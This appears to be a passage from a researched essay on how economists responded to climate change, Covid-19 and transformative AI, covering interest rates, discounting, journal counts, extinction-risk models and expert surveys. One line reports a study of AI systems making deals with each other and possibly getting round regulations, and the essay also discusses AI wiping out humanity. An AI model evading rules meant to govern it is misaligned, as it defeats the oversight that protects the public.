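Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be a better guide than anyone's opinion. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which began as a forum post in January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates showed no sign that investors expected transformative AI.

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, because an extra pound will matter less to them later. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. In both cases they save less and borrow more, which pushes up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). In the standard model:

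real rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction

With an impatience of 1%, an aversion of 1, expected growth of 2% a year and no chance of extinction, the model gives a real interest rate of 3%. The rate rises to 31% if people expect growth of 30% a year, and to 8% if they expect 2% growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction. When the post appeared, thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds paid about 1.5%. That is below even the 3% the model gives for ordinary growth with no extinction risk, so the model is not precise, but Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also found that real rates tended to be higher when people expected faster growth.

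An official who trusted the bond market in 2023 had a respectable reason not to plan for AGI. But the market is only as well informed as its investors, and those who disagree with it may not be able to correct it. A trader who bets on higher interest rates might wait many years to be proved right, and could not collect if AI caused human extinction. It is also uncertain whether expectations of AGI would raise or lower rates. People who expect AI to destroy their wages may save more now, which would lower rates.

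In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi report that long-term bond yields typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors had either lowered their growth forecasts or come to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. Neither is what we would expect if investors were becoming convinced that transformation was imminent.

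Using bond prices to defend the professions also risks counting the same opinion twice. If investors take their view of AI from economists, and economists are reassured by the bond market, their agreement adds little evidence that caution was reasonable.

### Telling scepticism from dismissal

People can want to believe sceptical arguments because they are comforting. The LessWrong post *AI is not normal technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and the post's author admits to the same wish. It is more useful, though, to ask whether sceptics give reasons, state a probability and change position when the evidence changes.

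When people give reasons for a view, others can work out what would count against it. Regulators or drug companies could disprove the claim that "clinical trials will still take ten years", but "AGI is science fiction" gives nobody anything to check. Giving probabilities lets others measure how wrong a forecast was. The superforecasters did badly on AI, but readers can see how badly because they wrote down numbers. The economist Daron Acemoglu has also risked being shown to be wrong by giving a low estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

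When AI passes a test, sceptics often propose a harder one, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. The new test may be fair, because the old one often turns out to have measured less than people thought. The accusation is justified when a sceptic's confidence never changes, however many tests AI passes.

Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons for their view and make some testable predictions, but they declined to attach probabilities to those predictions. They have changed their minds on some points. They first dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias, but later wrote that they had been wrong, because new AI features now reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them. They have also acknowledged that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

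Most lawyers, editors and officers never gave a reason for ignoring AGI or a numerical estimate, so this test cannot classify them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong enough to show that a careful person could have been sceptical in 2022, but it does not show that the people who stayed silent had thought about AGI carefully.

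## How economists took up climate change and the pandemic

Climate change posed many of the same difficulties for economists as advanced AI does. The warning came from another science, most of the harm lay decades ahead, and nobody had data on a much hotter world. A few economists started working on it in the 1970s, but the profession took more than forty years to treat it as a mainstream subject, compared with a few weeks for Covid-19.

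### From one economist to a government review

In 1965 a panel of scientists warned President Lyndon Johnson that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels might cause marked changes in the climate by 2000. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, took up the problem about ten years later, while visiting a research institute in Austria that also employed climate scientists. *How have economists thought about climate change?* (Economics Observatory, 2022) traces the 2°C limit in the Paris Agreement to papers he wrote in 1975 and 1977. He pointed out that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside the range of the past several hundred thousand years. The *American Economic Review* also printed an article by Nordhaus on carbon dioxide in 1977, though only among the papers from its annual conference.

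In 1992 Nordhaus published a model called DICE, short for Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. In DICE, the world economy emits carbon dioxide as it produces goods, the gas warms the planet, and the warming reduces output. Economists use the model to find the path of emission cuts that makes people best off over the next few centuries. It was small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so other economists could change an assumption and publish the result.

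In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which needed estimates of what warming would cost and how cheaply countries could cut emissions. Its first report came out in 1990, and in July 1991 the *Economic Journal* ran a forum on global warming. One contributor, William Cline, argued that uncertainty was not necessarily a reason to do nothing, and wanted economists to look 250 to 300 years ahead.

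In 1997, more than 2,000 economists signed a statement that climate change carried significant risks and justified preventive steps. It was the profession's first large collective position on the subject. In 2005, the British government asked its chief economist, Nicholas Stern, to review the economics of climate change with a team of officials. The Stern Review, published in October 2006, estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of at least 5% of world output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% if wider risks were counted. It estimated that avoiding the worst effects would cost about 1% of output.

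In January 2019, 27 Nobel laureates and all four living former heads of the Federal Reserve called for a carbon tax, with the revenue returned to households in equal payments. More than 3,500 American economists eventually signed their statement on carbon dividends. Congress did not pass the tax and in 2022 chose subsidies for clean energy instead.

### What the leading journals published

While thousands of economists were signing statements about climate change, hardly any were publishing articles on it in the leading general journals. Oswald and Stern (2019), in *Why are economists letting down the world on climate change?*, searched nine of these journals for articles with "climate", "carbon" or "warming". They removed irrelevant results by hand, such as articles on the climate of industrial relations, and left out conference proceedings, special issues and presidential addresses because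 they wanted to see what the journals ordinarily published.

Out of about 77,000 articles, 57 were about climate change, or one in 1,350. The *American Economic Review* published 19 of them, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the most cited journal in the field, published none. The exclusions lower the count (they would remove Nordhaus's 1977 article in the *American Economic Review*, for example), but climate change would still be an uncommon topic if every such paper were included.

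Oswald and Stern blamed a "Nash equilibrium", in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. They argued that economists want to please referees, and few referees work on climate change because few economists do. This is close to the career explanation for silence on AI, and both men are senior economists describing their own profession. But it is a guess, because they had no figures on how many climate papers the journals had rejected.

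Later counts suggest that the gap has narrowed but not closed. The Economics Observatory ran the same search in September 2021 and found 141 articles, but it included conference proceedings, which probably explains much of the jump from 19 to 65 in the *American Economic Review*. Without that journal, the count rose from 38 to 76, and even that increase may be overstated, because the notes to the new count do not mention removing false matches by hand. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* had published its first article on the subject by then, and in 2022 it published a study of the deaths that climate change will cause. That study had been a working paper since 2020, so its publication may have had little to do with Oswald and Stern's complaint.

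Other researchers counted differently and also found little:

- Cabrales, García and colleagues (2022), in *The Interactions of Social Norms about Climate Change*, looked for the phrase "climate change" in the abstracts of the top-five journals from 1999 to 2021. They found about two articles in the best years and none in most. In 2019 alone, 28 abstracts mentioned tax.
- Rethinking Economics' *Economics Journals' engagement in the planetary emergency* covered the top 300 journals from 2000 to 2019. In 71% of them, climate change accounted for less than 1% of articles.
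- Gomes, in *Economics Research in the Twenty-First Century*, classified 11,356 articles from the top five and two other prominent journals, from 2000 to 2024. He assigned 271 of them, or 2.4%, to the environment, a category much wider than climate change. Education had 574.

Economists who cared about climate change could still study it and publish, but mostly in specialist journals that would not help them much with tenure at a top department. The Economics Observatory also searched three of these journals and found 1,595 articles, eleven times as many as in the nine general ones. Three-quarters of them were in *Ecological Economics*, which belongs to a related but separate field. Career incentives seem to have influenced where economists published their climate research, and probably how many of them chose the subject.

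Those incentives cannot explain why central bankers said so little about climate change. Cabrales and colleagues found that presidents of the European Central Bank hardly used the words "climate change" in speeches before 2018, but used them in more than half of their speeches from 2019 onwards. In 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave a simpler reason for the neglect. Central bankers setting monetary policy looked two or three years ahead and financial regulators about ten, so nobody was responsible for a danger fifty years away.

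### What brought more economists in

A tractable model was evidently not enough to draw economists to climate change, since DICE had been available for 27 years when Oswald and Stern counted 57 articles. The model may even have made the subject look finished. Allan Hsiao, a Princeton economist, told the *New York Times* that some economists used to regard carbon as an ordinary externality, a cost that polluters impose on other people, and thought "We know how to address that" (DePillis, 2024). *We're All Climate Economists Now*, the article that quoted him, reported that climate sessions at the profession's main American conference had become so popular that people were standing at the back.

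Data did more to attract newcomers. Economists could now combine satellite images and decades of temperature and rainfall records with figures on crime, house prices or factory output, and apply the statistical methods their journals already rewarded. The harm was also becoming visible. Abigail Ostriker, a young economist, lost interest in climate policy after Congress rejected emissions trading around 2010, but returned to the subject once she saw how much work there was on adapting to floods and other damage. She wrote her doctoral paper on building rules in Florida's floodplains.

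More jobs for climate economists followed. On EconJobMarket, a site where universities and other employers recruit economists, 5.5% of advertisements mentioned climate change in 2023, up from 1.1% ten years earlier. The US government was also hiring, because from 2021 the Biden administration included climate change in its forecasts and its assessments of new regulations. Job advertisements can reflect existing interest in a subject as well as create it, but these made climate change a much safer choice of dissertation topic.

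The effect of demand from governments is harder to assess. The IPCC and the Stern Review gave specialists a reason to produce estimates, and the Stern Review started a fierce argument among prominent economists, but neither opened the general journals to the subject. Noy (2023), in *Economists are not engaged enough with the IPCC*, found that economists' representation in IPCC reports was declining and had always been weak in the volume on the effects of climate change. Noah Kaufman, who had worked on climate policy in the White House, told DePillis that economists needed "to catch up to the policymakers".

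### From catastrophe to the cost of one more tonne

While climate scientists asked how hot the planet might become and what might collapse, economists mostly asked how much harm one more tonne of carbon dioxide would do, which they call the social cost of carbon. If a tonne does $50 of harm, a government should tax it at $50, and companies will then make every emissions cut that costs them less than $50 a tonne.

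Much of the harm will come long after the tonne is emitted, so the answer depends on the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future losses. The usual formula, also used for real interest rates, adds together impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and growth multiplied by aversion to uneven consumption. Stern thought it wrong to count people for less because they are born later, so he set impatience at zero. With an aversion of 1, growth of 1.3% and a 0.1% chance of extinction, his rate was 1.4%. Nordhaus wanted a rate closer to the returns investors earn. In 2007 he used an impatience of 1.5%, an aversion of 2 and growth of about 2%, which gives 5.5%.

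If warming will cause £1 trillion of damage in a hundred years, Stern's discount rate justifies spending up to £249 billion today to prevent it, while Nordhaus's justifies less than £5 billion. Most of their disagreement about how fast to cut emissions came from this choice of rate, which climate measurements cannot settle.

Stern accounted for human extinction with that 0.1% a year, which adds up to a chance of almost 10% over a century. The figure covered extinction from any cause, and he used it in the formula only to give slightly less weight to the future, since there might be nobody left to benefit.

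The damage from severe warming also looked surprisingly small in DICE. In the 2016 version, 3°C of warming cost 2.1% of world output and 6°C cost 8.5%. At 2% annual growth, an 8.5% loss delays reaching any given level of income by about four and a half years. Warming of 6°C would make the planet hotter than at any time in human history. Nobody had observed an economy in such conditions, so the 8.5% came from extending a curve drawn through estimates for much smaller changes.

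Martin Weitzman of Harvard made the best-known objection in 2009, arguing that economists know too little about extreme warming to assume that its probability falls quickly with each extra degree. Suppose each extra degree triples the loss but is only a quarter as likely as the one before. Each degree then adds three-quarters as much to the expected loss as the last, and the total is finite. But if each degree is half as likely as the one before, it adds one and a half times as much, and the total grows without limit. The worst cases then dominate the calculation, and the discount rate hardly matters.

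Nordhaus replied that this result requires people to be willing to pay almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of disaster, which they plainly aren't. The same argument would justify unlimited spending on many other dangers. Weitzman had already seen this problem and listed several comparable threats, including pandemics and runaway computer systems. He concluded that economists should present their estimates with much less confidence and study the extremes, but he did not claim that the expected loss was really infinite. His article appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, which is not one of the top five economics journals.

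Critics have attacked the whole approach. Brookes and Wagner, in *Climate Economics*, argued that economists failed to understand the climate crisis because they divide problems into small pieces and think about the next step rather than the total. Frank Ackerman, in AlterNet's *Climate Economics in Four Easy Pieces*, accused mainstream economists of taking over from climate sceptics in supplying reasons to do nothing. In Project Syndicate's *What Climate Change Requires of Economics*, Daron Acemoglu urged the field to reconsider some of its most deeply held assumptions.

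The best reply is that officials can use a marginal cost without first agreeing on the chance of collapse. In 2007 an American appeals court ruled that regulators could not treat lower carbon emissions as worth nothing when they set fuel standards, so they needed a number, which economists could supply. The US government's central estimate of this cost was about $21 a tonne in 2010 and $190 in 2023, so the method does not always favour inaction. Economists who use it are not necessarily complacent either. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* reports that, in a survey of 738 economists who had published on climate change in leading journals, respondents were more alarmed than economists had been five years earlier.

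A good estimate of the harm from one more tonne of emissions does not tell a government how much to spend on avoiding the worst case. Economists chose to estimate that harm because it was a question they could answer, and the answer was useful. But people mistakenly took a small marginal cost as evidence that the total danger was small.

### The pandemic

Scientists had been warning about pandemics for years, especially after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and a few economists had listened. In 2018 Victoria Fan, Dean Jamison and Lawrence Summers put the expected cost of pandemic influenza at about $500 billion a year, or 0.6% of world income. In September 2019 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a flu pandemic could kill half a million Americans and cost the country up to $3.8 trillion.

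The council was no quicker than others to recognise the danger when it came. On 18 February 2020 its acting chairman, Tomas Philipson, told reporters that the coronavirus was not as big a threat as people claimed. China had sealed off Wuhan almost four weeks earlier, and the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. American share prices reached a record the day after Philipson spoke, then fell by a third by late March. On 22 February the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) said it expected the virus to lower world growth that year by about 0.1 percentage points. The world economy instead shrank by about 3%.

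These forecasts were understandable, because SARS and the 2009 swine flu had done little lasting damage to the world economy, and an economist who relied on recent cases would have expected the same again. The IMF had also said it was looking at worse scenarios, but most people remembered only the central forecast.

Economists responded very quickly once the virus reached Europe and the United States. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) released its first three papers on Covid-19 in late February, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Economic Research on COVID-19*. The Centre for Economic Policy Research started a journal, *Covid Economics*, that published papers within days of receiving them. The journal's first issue came out on 5 April with six papers, and its fourteenth on 6 May, according to Conversable Economist's *A New Real-Time Journal* (2020). A VoxEU column counted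 798 working papers in the two organisations' main series from January to April 2020, many of them from March and April. The average for the same months of the previous five years was 606. The NBER alone eventually released more than 700 papers on the pandemic.

Economists could work so fast partly because they did not have to invent a model. Since 1927, epidemiologists had used one that groups people as susceptible, infected or recovered, and economists added work and shopping to it. They also had daily figures on infections and spending, and governments badly wanted advice. Contributors to *Covid Economics* gave up little by publishing there, since many journals agreed to consider papers that had already appeared in it. As they had with climate change, economists treated the pandemic as a problem of weighing one harm against another, and a paper in the fourteenth issue was called *Optimal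 Lockdown*.

Senior economists wrote much of this early work, while junior and mid-career economists were less likely to switch to the new subject. The career explanation predicts this pattern, but lockdown could also help explain it. Women made up about 20% of authors on other topics but only 12% on Covid-19, which suggests that caring for children at home may have kept some younger economists from starting new research.

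Economists' interest in the pandemic faded quickly. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia tracked phrases in 281,102 economics papers from 1985 to 2025. Economists' use of "COVID crisis" peaked in the second quarter of 2022, only two quarters after its peak in the *New York Times*. The lag for "global financial crisis" was two and a half years. Nearly all the pandemic research came out within three years. Papers in the study that used newer phrases were 50% less likely to be in a top journal than other papers with similar citations, so editors remained cautious about new topics despite the pandemic.

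### How long each step took

The table shows the time elapsed since the 1965 warning for climate change and since the emergency declaration of 30 January 2020 for Covid-19. It gives the first clear example of each step, which may come long before most economists took part.

| Step | Climate change | Trigger | Covid-19 | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 10 years (Nordhaus, 1975) | Contact with climate scientists | 3 weeks (IMF forecast) | Spread in China |
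| Study | 10 years (the same papers) | Contact with climate scientists | 4 weeks (first NBER papers) | Spread beyond China |
| Collective position | 32 years (statement of 1997) | Treaty negotiations | 8 weeks (poll of leading economists on lockdowns) | Lockdowns |
| Money and staff | 40 years (Stern's team, 2005) | Government commission | 9 weeks (*Covid Economics*) | Flood of papers |
| Action | 40 years (European carbon market, 2005) | Climate treaty | No clear date | Doctors led on infection control |

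The European carbon market belongs in the last row because economists had proposed tradable pollution permits in the 1960s. Finland was already taxing carbon in 1990, before DICE existed, so governments did not always wait for economists to finish their studies. Economists did a lot to design wage subsidies and other Covid-19 relief in March 2020, but these measures protected incomes more than they reduced infections.

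Economists were quick to take up the pandemic only if the count starts when it began. Measured from SARS, they took 17 years to give pandemics serious attention, and they did so in response to an actual outbreak. Their slower work on climate change was partly a response to a forecast. Nordhaus was writing about warming decades before anyone could see its effects in economic data, though few of his colleagues joined him until they could see them.

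Two cases cannot show which trigger mattered most. Economists facing Covid-19 had a ready-made model, fresh data, worried governments and personal danger all at once, so nobody can say how they would have reacted to any one of these alone. The climate record is a little more informative because its triggers came at different times, and the model and the government review both came well before economists took up the subject in large numbers. It still does not show whether economists would have moved sooner if the harm had been more obvious or the journals more welcoming.

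In both cases, economists also had time to catch up. Warming is gradual enough that research begun in 2020 can still affect how bad it gets, and most people survived the pandemic's first wave while economists were learning about it. Economists would not have that time with a danger that did most of its harm in the first few weeks.

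## How economists took up advanced AI

Economists were studying advanced AI well before Fischer complained, in 2022, that their forecasts never mentioned it. In 2015 William Nordhaus, who had built the DICE climate model, asked whether computers were about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, and concluded that most of the evidence was against it. The NBER held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, said there that he doubted there was very much people could do that computers would never learn. But the conference volume, published in 2019, dealt mostly with narrow systems that excel at specific tasks, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to a later NBER volume, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

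### Models of growth and extinction

In the 2019 volume's chapter on growth, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones stressed bottlenecks. In a simple example, making anything takes many tasks in fixed proportions. If AI takes over the tasks that fill half of all working hours, people can move to the remaining tasks and output doubles. Output then stops rising because nobody is left to move. If AI takes over 90% of the hours, output rises tenfold, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. The limit disappears only when AI can do everything, so growth forecasts can vary enormously with small differences in assumptions about what AI will never do.

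In 2023, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI can do both production and research. In these models, a richer economy builds more AI, the AI finds better ideas, and the ideas make the economy richer still, so the growth rate keeps rising. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, place this review at the optimistic end of the field. The models show what would follow from full automation, but not whether it will happen. Growth could still slow if some fixed resource, such as land or minerals, ran short.

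In a 2023 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford growth theorist Charles Jones asked how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster economic growth. He found that the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose people value a year of life at six times a year's income, and AI will either make everyone ten times richer or kill everyone. They should accept up to a 28% chance of extinction if their aversion to uneven consumption is 1, but only 13% if it is 2. If AI would make everyone a thousand times richer, those limits rise to 54% and 14%. At an aversion of 2, no amount of money can add more than a sixth to the value of being alive, so people have little reason to risk extinction for it. Jones also found that people should accept more risk if AI would help them live longer, because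 they would then be risking their lives for more years of life, not just more money.

By 2023, at least one prominent economist, Jones, had modelled an existential risk from AI using tools familiar to graduate students. The person who answered Fischer had expected economists to speak up because they knew enough decision theory. Jones fits that description well, but very few other economists did the same.

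### A sceptical calculation

The best-known estimate from the sceptical side is much more down to earth. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT asked how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. His method needs only two numbers:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

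To estimate the share of tasks affected, Acemoglu started from an earlier estimate that AI could substantially speed up about 20% of work, measured by its value. A study of computer vision suggested that companies would find it profitable to automate about 23% of such tasks within ten years. Multiplying the two gives a share of 4.6%. To estimate the cost saving, he averaged two experiments, in which AI had saved 40% and 14% of people's time, to get 27%. Labour makes up a little over half the cost of the tasks, so the total saving is about 14.4%. The productivity gain is 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66% over the decade, which is roughly the 0.07 percentage points a year that Karger and colleagues quote.

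The first row of the table shows this calculation. The other rows use the same formula with invented inputs.

| Assumption | Share of tasks | Cost saving | Gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| AI does every task it could speed up in 2024 | 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| It also halves the cost of those tasks | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.0% |
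| AI does most work at half the cost | 60% | 50% | 30% | 2.7% |

The formula works best for small changes, so the last row is only a rough guide, but it shows that the method isn't biased towards small answers. Acemoglu's answer is small because he asked what companies would do with AI much like that of 2024 and left out any speed-up in scientific research. Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of task estimates and got between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year, at least seven times Acemoglu's figure.

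Karger and colleagues argue that the views of Acemoglu and the optimists can be partly reconciled, because they agree on the mechanisms but are considering different kinds of AI. A finance ministry could sensibly use Acemoglu's figure of 0.07 points in next year's budget forecast, but it would be wrong to cite that figure as evidence that AGI would hardly matter, because his calculation did not cover AGI.

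### The Stanford conference

A more organised effort began in March 2024 with a workshop at Asilomar funded by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The resulting *ETAI White Paper* (2024) called on economists to accelerate research on transformative AI. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) then listed nine "Grand Challenges" for the field, including safety risks as well as growth, income distribution and the concentration of power.

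The same three economists organised the NBER's *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that AI companies would succeed in building what Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. This means millions of systems that match the brightest people in almost every field and work 10 to 100 times faster. The authors were to say what this would mean for their own specialty, but did not have to say whether it was likely.

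This was a clever way to keep referees from disputing the premise, because the organisers supplied it and nobody had to defend it. The resulting volume contains sixteen studies, and some of them follow the assumption a long way:

- Pascual Restrepo found that wages would tend towards the cost of the computing power needed to copy a person's work. If a computer could do an hour of legal work for $2, a lawyer would eventually earn about $2 an hour. Labour's share of income would approach zero.
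- Korinek and Lee Lockwood asked how governments could raise money once there was little labour income to tax. They would first tax consumption and later tax autonomous AI systems directly.
- Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued that AI could make central planning more efficient than markets, which would concentrate power in whoever controlled the AI.
- Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh treated AI systems as economic actors that make deals with each other, and considered whether they might get round regulations designed for people.

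Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, observed that about half the papers avoided the hypothetical. An economist might, for instance, measure which of today's office workers would find it hardest to change jobs. The results could be useful for the next few years, but if AI could do all office work, there would be few other office jobs for these workers to move to.

Cunningham's experience suggests one reason that has little to do with pride or career. In *Taking AGI Literally*, a draft posted on his website in April 2026, he admitted that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. He had read the arguments but not absorbed them. Once he thought it through, he concluded that it might happen and that things would then "go bananas". If this could happen to a specialist, many of his colleagues may never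 have thought about the question enough to form an opinion, let alone hide one.

The conference also provides a partial test of the career explanation. When a respected outlet invited papers on transformative AI, well-known economists such as Joseph Stiglitz and Susan Athey wrote them, so a lack of outlets had probably been holding some work back. These economists are senior and have little to lose, which fits the career explanation. However, the organisers commissioned the papers, so the papers don't show that economists already had unpublished work on the subject. And if economists avoided the question in about half of the papers even after the organisers had removed the usual penalties, something besides the journals was discouraging them from answering it.

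### What it is worth paying to avoid extinction

Charles Jones wrote the last chapter of the volume, on how much to spend to reduce existential risk from AI. He starts from the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide whether a safer road is worth the money. Economists estimate it from how much people spend, or how much pay they give up, to avoid small risks of death.

American agencies value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US output per person, roughly $90,000. Spending 1% of national output on AI safety every year for a decade would cost about $9,000 a person. That would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 0.09 percentage points, even without counting the lives of future generations.

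According to Agrawal and colleagues, Jones calculated that the best level of spending to reduce the risk from advanced AI probably exceeds 1% of output a year. His baseline estimate is around 16%, roughly five times what the United States spends on defence. The range is wide because nobody knows much about how large the risk is or how far money can reduce it. If nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, the first billion dollars may buy a lot of useful research and the next hundred billion very little. Jones's calculation supports spending far more than the world does now, but it is a poor guide to the exact amount.

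Jones also departed from how most economists had treated climate change by pricing the worst case first. They had priced one more tonne of carbon dioxide and said little about the worst case. The NBER does not allow its publications to make policy recommendations, so even this chapter could only estimate what government spending would be worth, not recommend it.

### What economists forecast

The most detailed evidence on what economists believe comes from a survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts and offered them $100 an hour to complete a questionnaire that took about eight hours on average. Only 147 experts, or 3%, finished it. After removing those who did not meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of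 the public.

Respondents first judged how capable AI would be by the end of 2030, choosing among three scenarios:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can write a literature review as well as a good doctoral student and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
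- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in days or months, and robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it would be as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 12.6%, and the public put it at 18.1%.

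These answers suggest that economists don't regard advanced AI as fictional. Fischer had argued that a 20% chance of AGI within thirty years should dominate any medium-term economic forecast. The surveyed economists put the chance of something at least as dramatic within about five years at 14% on average. Yet they forecast growth of 2.5% a year, barely above the recent rate of 2.4%.

The next table shows the median forecasts for 2050. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62% in early 2026.

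| Group | Expected growth | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Expected participation | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The median economist expected growth of 3.5% even in a scenario where machines had surpassed people at most work twenty years earlier, which is slower than American growth between 1951 and 1973. Labor force participation would fall to 55%, and Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% growth that some writers on transformative AI consider possible.

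Economists gave several reasons for expecting so little. The most common was that new technologies spread slowly, as electricity and personal computers did. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. Some considered that existential risk might slow growth, which is true, but slower growth is only a small part of the harm people would care about.

Karger and colleagues found that economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 differed mainly because economists disagreed about what AI would do to the economy at a given level of ability. That disagreement made up 16% of the total spread in the forecasts, while disagreement about how fast AI would improve made up only 0.3%. The rest, about 84%, was each economist's own uncertainty. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how good AI will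 get, which is the opposite of this finding.

The last figure is so small partly because economists expect even rapid AI progress to add little to growth. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, and both think it would add 0.8 percentage points to growth. Their forecasts will differ by only 0.1 points. If both thought it would add 25 points, their forecasts would differ by more than three points.

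The result may also be less clear than it looks. Two people who chose the rapid scenario may have imagined very different machines, so some apparent disagreement about the economy may be disagreement about AI. Historical growth rates were prominent on the screen, which may have kept forecasts close to them. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those who did not, and only two came from the group of famous economists that Karger and colleagues had tried to recruit.

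If the finding is right, though, more impressive AI will do little to change economists' minds. In February 2026, a related panel of experts considered rapid progress more likely, but its economic forecasts were hardly different. Economists who think this way are waiting for AI to change the economic data rather than for better test scores.

The survey also covered six policies. Among economists, retraining for displaced workers was the most popular, with 72% in favour, and a guaranteed job for everyone was the least popular, with 14%. A majority, 56%, supported a federal programme that would spend 0.4% of national output a year on speeding up AI, which shows that economists can expect AI to be very capable and still want more of it sooner. None of the six policies was meant to keep AI under control, so the survey did not measure whether economists would support such a policy.

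### Critics of the models

Some AI researchers think economists get modest answers because their models assume away the possibilities that matter most. Jan Kulveit's essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* accuses them of changing a few parameters and leaving the structure of the economy as it is. In their models, people still own the machines and governments still enforce contracts. Restrepo's result, for example, puts wages near the cost of computing. That might be tolerable for people who own shares in the computers, but only if they can keep their property when they no longer contribute anything to production, and economists can't test that with a model that assumes property is secure.

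Steven Byrnes, in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, argues that economists' training misleads them about future AI. They learn that extra workers do not permanently lower wages, because people find new things for them to do. They also learn that a manufactured product usually gets cheaper as companies make more of it. AGI would be both a worker and a product, so both lessons would apply, but they imply opposite things about its price. Byrnes also objects to the usual assumption that people and AI systems would trade peacefully, since a much stronger party could take what it wanted.

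In *Economists, mobilize*, Joel Becker worries more about how few people work on advanced AI than about their models. He thinks the field is working far below its proper capacity, and contrasts this with the early months of Covid-19, when economists wrote some poor papers but treated the matter as urgent. He also claims to know tenured professors in top-ten departments who privately agree with him. This is slight evidence of hidden concern, though it comes from one person with a cause to promote.

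One reply from economists and their defenders is that doubts about superintelligence in the next decade are normal in every academic field, so economics training can hardly be the cause. This is fair, but it excuses economists only if they have no special responsibility for thinking about growth. Another reply is that economics studies how people use scarce resources, so it offers little insight into a world where nothing is scarce or nobody is alive. This is weaker, because Jones applied economics to extinction by asking how much people should spend beforehand to prevent it.

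A better reply is that AI forecasters make convenient assumptions too. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* describes projections in which the economy grows by 50% in 2032. The forecasters get this result by assuming that AI will soon replace people in research and that work only people can do adds almost nothing to output. Windfall Trust thinks these assumptions leave out most of the frictions economists study. The bottleneck example shows how much they matter, because output can rise tenfold but no further if people remain essential for even 10% of working hours.

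Both sides can therefore get the answer they expect by choosing what to hold fixed. The criticism of economists is still more serious where danger is concerned, because forecasters who wrongly ignore bottlenecks will only overestimate growth, while economists who wrongly assume that people will stay in control will produce forecasts that fail when people most need a warning. This criticism no longer applies to the whole field, since Hadfield and Koh dropped the assumption that AI is only a tool.

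### Central banks

Central banks took up the subject at about the same time as universities. In June 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a short article by Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr with a chart of three possible futures for American income per person. In the first, AI raises growth slightly for a decade. In the second, income rises sharply as machines learn to improve themselves. In the third, income drops to zero because machines have wiped out humanity. Wynne and Derr saw little evidence for giving either extreme much weight and regarded the modest case as more reasonable.

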